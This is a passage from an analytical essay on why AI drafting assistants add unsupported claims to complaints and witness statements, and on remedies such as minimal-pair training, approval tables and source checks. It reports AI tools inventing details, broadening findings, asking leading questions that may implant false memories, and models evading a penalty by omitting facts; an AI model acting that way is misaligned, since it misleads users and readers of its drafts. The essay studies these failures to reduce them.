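When forceful and measured drafts score equally, preference optimisation leaves the share of forceful drafts at the 20% the model had before this stage. So if better-informed raters merely stopped favouring forceful drafts, the model would still produce the ones it learned from the training text. Removing those would require penalising forceful drafts enough that measured ones score higher.

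A penalty for unsupported claims works only as well as the developer can detect them, and Wei and colleagues found that penalties removed coercion more easily than false information. A model can also avoid the penalty by writing less, so the score should also fall when a draft omits a fact or allegation that the person gave.

Another option is to train on minimal pairs in which the plain draft wins. For the Henderson account, the winning draft could be:

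> I am writing to make a formal complaint. On 3 March my manager moved me off the Henderson account. She said they needed someone with more energy. I am 58. Two younger colleagues stayed on the account. Please look into this decision.

The losing draft would be the same letter with "said" changed to "admitted". Other losing drafts, matched for length, could add "deliberately" or "because of my age".

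If the milder draft won every time, the model could learn to avoid strong words. The training set therefore also needs accounts that support them. If an employee reports that the manager admitted age was the reason, the draft that keeps "admitted" should beat the one that weakens it to "said". Without such examples, the training could overcorrect, as Bharadwaj and colleagues' retraining did for some features.

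To check whether the pairs worked, a developer could train a second assistant on the same number of unrelated pairs, then count the unsupported claims each assistant makes in kinds of complaint that the training didn't cover, such as letters to landlords. The count should include unsupported claims in ordinary words, since the training might change the model's vocabulary without making it more faithful to the user's account.

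### Changing what the model knows about the user's purpose

If an assistant infers the wrong goal, it can ask the user, for example, whether they want a record, an informal conversation or a formal finding against someone. This should help people who want a record, but it could make drafts worse for those who want to win.

In the earlier expected-value example, the model chose the characterised draft only if the probability that the user wanted to win was above about 0.77. A model that estimated the probability at 0.6 would write the plain draft. If the user then confirmed that they wanted to win, the probability would rise to 1 and the model would switch to the characterised draft.

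Telling the model how the reader will treat conclusions avoids this problem, because it raises the value of a plain draft to someone who wants to win, and can therefore raise the threshold out of reach. The user could write: "I want to win. The investigator will ignore conclusions that the facts don't support, and will question me about every sentence." A model that acted on this might produce the following:

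> I am raising a formal grievance about my removal from the Henderson account on 3 March. My manager said they needed someone with more energy. I am 58, and two younger colleagues stayed on the account. Please ask her why she moved me and not them, and what she meant by more energy.

The last sentence points the investigator to the possible link with age without asserting it. In a note outside the letter, the assistant could tell the employee that they haven't said whether they think age was the reason, and offer to include this as their belief if they do.

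What the model is told about the reader has to be true, because some readers do take conclusions into account. A test should also vary the user's goal and the reader separately. If letters written to win became plainer when the model learned that the reader ignored conclusions, the remedy would have worked, and the model had probably been overestimating what characterisation achieves.

The opposite approach is to keep the desired conclusion away from the model. *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (Kulkarni, Yang et al., 2025) describes a system that drafts reports from the audio of police body cameras. The system is from Axon, which sells the cameras and employs most of the paper's authors. The officer enters the type of incident and the severity of the charge, but the drafting model doesn't use either. The designers did this so that the draft would reflect the transcript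 and make no conclusory statements about the suspect.

In a double-blind comparison, 24 experts rated 113 pairs of reports, apparently on a scale of 1 to 5. One report in each pair was written with the system and the other without it.

| Average rating | Without the system | With the system |
|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | 4.12 | 4.13 |
| Objectivity | 4.11 | 4.12 |
| Completeness | 3.73 | 3.83 |
| Terminology | 3.97 | 4.20 |
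| Coherence | 3.75 | 4.05 |

Only the differences in terminology and coherence were statistically significant. This mildly eases the concern that the system would make reports less neutral, but it doesn't show that withholding the charge helped. No version of the system received the charge for comparison, and officers had to edit the drafts before submitting them.

For a complaint, the equivalent would be to give the model only the source account and ask for a plain statement of events, without mentioning a complaint or a dispute. This might work well in practice, but it would reveal little about the cause because it removes the cues to both the genre and the user's goal at once. Self-blinding conceals only which party is the user.

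### Instructions to be accurate

Many users would start by telling the model to be accurate. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, found that this can make summaries less accurate. They compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts and looked for conclusions that had become broader. For example, one abstract reported that weight-loss surgery "was associated" with a lower incidence of certain cancers among the adults studied, and DeepSeek's summary changed this to "is associated". They also counted summaries that dropped a quantity or turned a finding into a recommendation.

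One of their prompts, which included an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies, raised the odds of a broad conclusion to 1.9 times those under a simple request for a summary (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). The next table gives the share of summaries of 100 medical abstracts that contained a broad conclusion where the abstract had none.

| Model | Simple request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
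|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 48% | 61% |
| DeepSeek | 29% | 67% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 71% | 73% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 8% |

Claude's summaries improved, so the effect is not universal. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that it may resemble what happens when people are told not to think of something and then think of it more, but they didn't test this. All the models date from early 2025 or before. Changing a tense is also a different fault from inventing a motive.

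The study is still a good reason not to rely on a general request for accuracy in a complaint. Requests for a "minimal edit" failed in a similar way with student essays. A more specific instruction might work better, such as "use 'said' for anything people said, and give no motive, cause or pattern that I haven't given you". The user can at least check whether the model followed it. A fair test would compare this instruction with a general request and with no instruction, on several models.

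Temperature affected how broad the claims were, although it had no systematic effect on style in the tests by Milička and colleagues. The odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7. Most chat apps don't let users change this setting.

*PLAWBENCH* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of Chinese legal work, includes instructions closer to the complaint problem. In each of its 40 drafting tasks, the model writes a claim or a defence from a client's disorganised story, which contains unreasonable demands, wrong legal terms and misleading details. According to the appendix, the drafting prompt makes the model filter out irrelevant emotional descriptions and keep the legally significant facts. But the prompt printed there doesn't mention emotion. It tells the model to watch for traps and inconsistencies in the client's story. The researchers didn't compare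 drafts written with and without an instruction to filter out emotion, so the benchmark shows only that its designers considered the filtering desirable.

The drafting prompt also sets a length of 2,500 to 3,000 characters, while the prompts for these tasks average 2,574. A minimum length could lead a model to pad a short account, and it would be a particularly bad idea for the Henderson account, which is four sentences long.

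Another PLawBench prompt, for interviewing clients, is more specific. It bans judgemental labels such as "scumbag" and "abuser" and focuses questions on times, places, people, actions, amounts, evidence and sources. A developer could easily adapt both rules for drafting.

### Checking the draft, whatever the cause

Some remedies act on the finished text, so they don't require knowing why the model added something. The assistant can mark each sentence as reported or inferred, a separate check can compare every claim with the source account, and the user can approve or reject each addition. Police Professional's *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* sets a similar standard for evidence in criminal cases, that it should be possible to establish where information came from.

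The Henderson complaint could reach the employee in this form:

| Sentence in the draft | Basis in the account | What the employee decides |
|---|---|---|
| On 3 March my manager moved me off the Henderson account. | Reported | – |
| She said they needed someone with more energy. | Reported, perhaps not word for word | Whether the wording is right |
| I am 58. Two younger colleagues stayed on the account. | Reported | – |
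| I believe my age was part of the reason. | Inferred from the remark and the ages | Keep, change or delete |

If the employee keeps the last sentence because they believe it, it becomes part of their account and is no longer an unsupported characterisation. In a court statement, the witness's approval may not be enough. The New South Wales ban on rephrasing a witness's evidence, for example, has no exception for changes the witness approves.

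A check against the source account would also catch invented facts. Hertfordshire police piloted a tool that wrote witness statements from interviews with victims of domestic abuse. The Open University's *Findings from an evaluation of the pilot application of AI* reports that the tool's statements contained invented content. Calder, Oswald and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI in criminal justice*, cite a statement from the pilot that described a woman as being of average height with brown hair, although nobody had described her in the interview. Someone who read only the statement would have no reason to doubt the description.

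When the transcript lacks something the report needs, Axon's system writes a marked gap for the officer to fill. The officer must edit every gap before continuing and then sign the report with their full name. A gap has an advantage over a suggested sentence because it prompts the person for a fact without proposing an answer. But an officer could fill every gap without carefully reading the text between them.

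### A trial with eyewitnesses

Approval also depends on the user's memory, and a chatbot's help may influence how people see an event. In *Tell Me What I Missed*, Zhou, Gong and colleagues (2026) showed 28 people a silent 36-second surveillance video of a shop robbery. After 15 minutes, each person wrote a witness statement with help from GPT-4. Thirteen used the default version, and the other 15 used a version that followed an eyewitness interview protocol and asked open questions, such as what colour a vehicle was instead of whether it was red.

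An hour later, both groups answered 50 factual questions about the video and did equally well, averaging 24.23 in the default group and 24.20 in the guided group. But the default group judged the intruder more harshly, averaging 8.15 on a scale where higher numbers meant a more favourable view, compared with 10.00 in the guided group (p = 0.043).

This is weak support for the idea that an interview protocol produces a more neutral view of events. The researchers compared the groups on four attitude scales and found a difference on only one. If none of the differences were real and the scales were independent, there would still be about a 19% chance of at least one result below p = 0.05. The study also had no group without GPT, so it can't show whether the default version made people harsher or the protocol made them more lenient.

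Zhou and colleagues did not score the wording of the statements, so the experiment can't show whether the default GPT used more loaded language. It also can't separate the three explanations, because the protocol changed the questions, the conversational style and the model's apparent role at once.

The participant interviews are more useful for designing an approval step. One person in the default group called GPT's text "very sensationalized instead of like a report". Another noticed that GPT had added a voice to its account of the silent video, and got it to correct the text. The same person suspected that GPT had added other details too, but didn't remember the scene well enough to correct them. People may therefore approve additions that they would reject if they remembered the event better.

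Researchers could test an approval step by planting false additions in drafts about a filmed event and counting how many witnesses reject. They should also count the true sentences witnesses reject, since someone who rejected everything would catch every planted addition.

A system that questions the user needs to avoid leading questions. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024) describes an experiment by Loftus and Palmer in which people who had watched film of a car accident gave different speed estimates depending on the verb in the question, such as "hit" or "contacted". In the robbery study, the default GPT asked one participant whether an accomplice had been acting as a lookout. A question like "How long has she been targeting you?" could plant the "ongoing campaign" in the employee's account before the model drafts anything. It is safer to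 ask, "Has anything else happened that you want to include?"

### The cost of a plain complaint

A complaint that only states facts may leave the employee less protected. In Great Britain, section 27 of the Equality Act 2010 protects people from retaliation for alleging a breach of the Act. The allegation doesn't have to be explicit, but if a grievance only reports a remark, an age and a change of work, the employer may argue that the employee never made one. Adding "I believe this was age discrimination" would make the allegation much clearer. An assistant should therefore ask whether the employee wants to make it, and explain why it might matter.

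People without lawyers need this help most, because they may not know which facts matter or what to call the wrong. In PLawBench, the marking scheme for claimants' documents gives credit for choosing the most favourable legal basis and matching the facts to it, so a bare list of events would lose marks. Shi and colleagues also point out that clients may say someone "defrauded" them when the legal requirements for fraud are missing. A draft that copied the word could mislead the reader about the claim, so the assistant should raise the problem with the client. It should be cautious when doing so, because the best model earned only 64% of the marks for claimants' documents.

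Removing emotion can also weaken a complaint. Calder and colleagues warn that a model may tone down a victim's feelings or replace offensive language, even though the exact words could help prove an offence. If the Henderson manager had sworn at the employee, the complaint should quote the manager. A filter for emotional language should therefore apply to what the model adds, not to the person's own account.

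Approval steps can leave a record of earlier drafts that causes problems later. According to Calder and colleagues, police in England and Wales should list earlier drafts of a witness statement among their unused material in criminal cases. If a model invents a detail and the witness removes it, the defence could still use the earlier draft to suggest that the witness changed their story. In the Hertfordshire pilot, the duty to disclose every version also created extra work. These rules don't apply to workplace grievances, but an employee may still have to explain an abandoned draft if the dispute reaches a tribunal.

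A remedy aimed at the wrong cause may only move the problem:

| Remedy | Cause it assumes | What may happen if the cause is different |
|---|---|---|
| A chronology before the complaint | Genre prior | The chronology is plain, but accusations return when the model writes to win |
| Raters who check drafts against the account | Preference optimisation | Drafts stay as heated as they were before that stage of training |
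| Asking the user's purpose | Intent inference | The model writes the same angry complaint for someone who wants a record |
| Telling the model how the reader treats conclusions | Intent inference | The letter still follows the usual wording of complaints |

A user who tries one of these remedies should compare the final letter with the original account, even if the chronology looked accurate or the assistant asked sensible questions.
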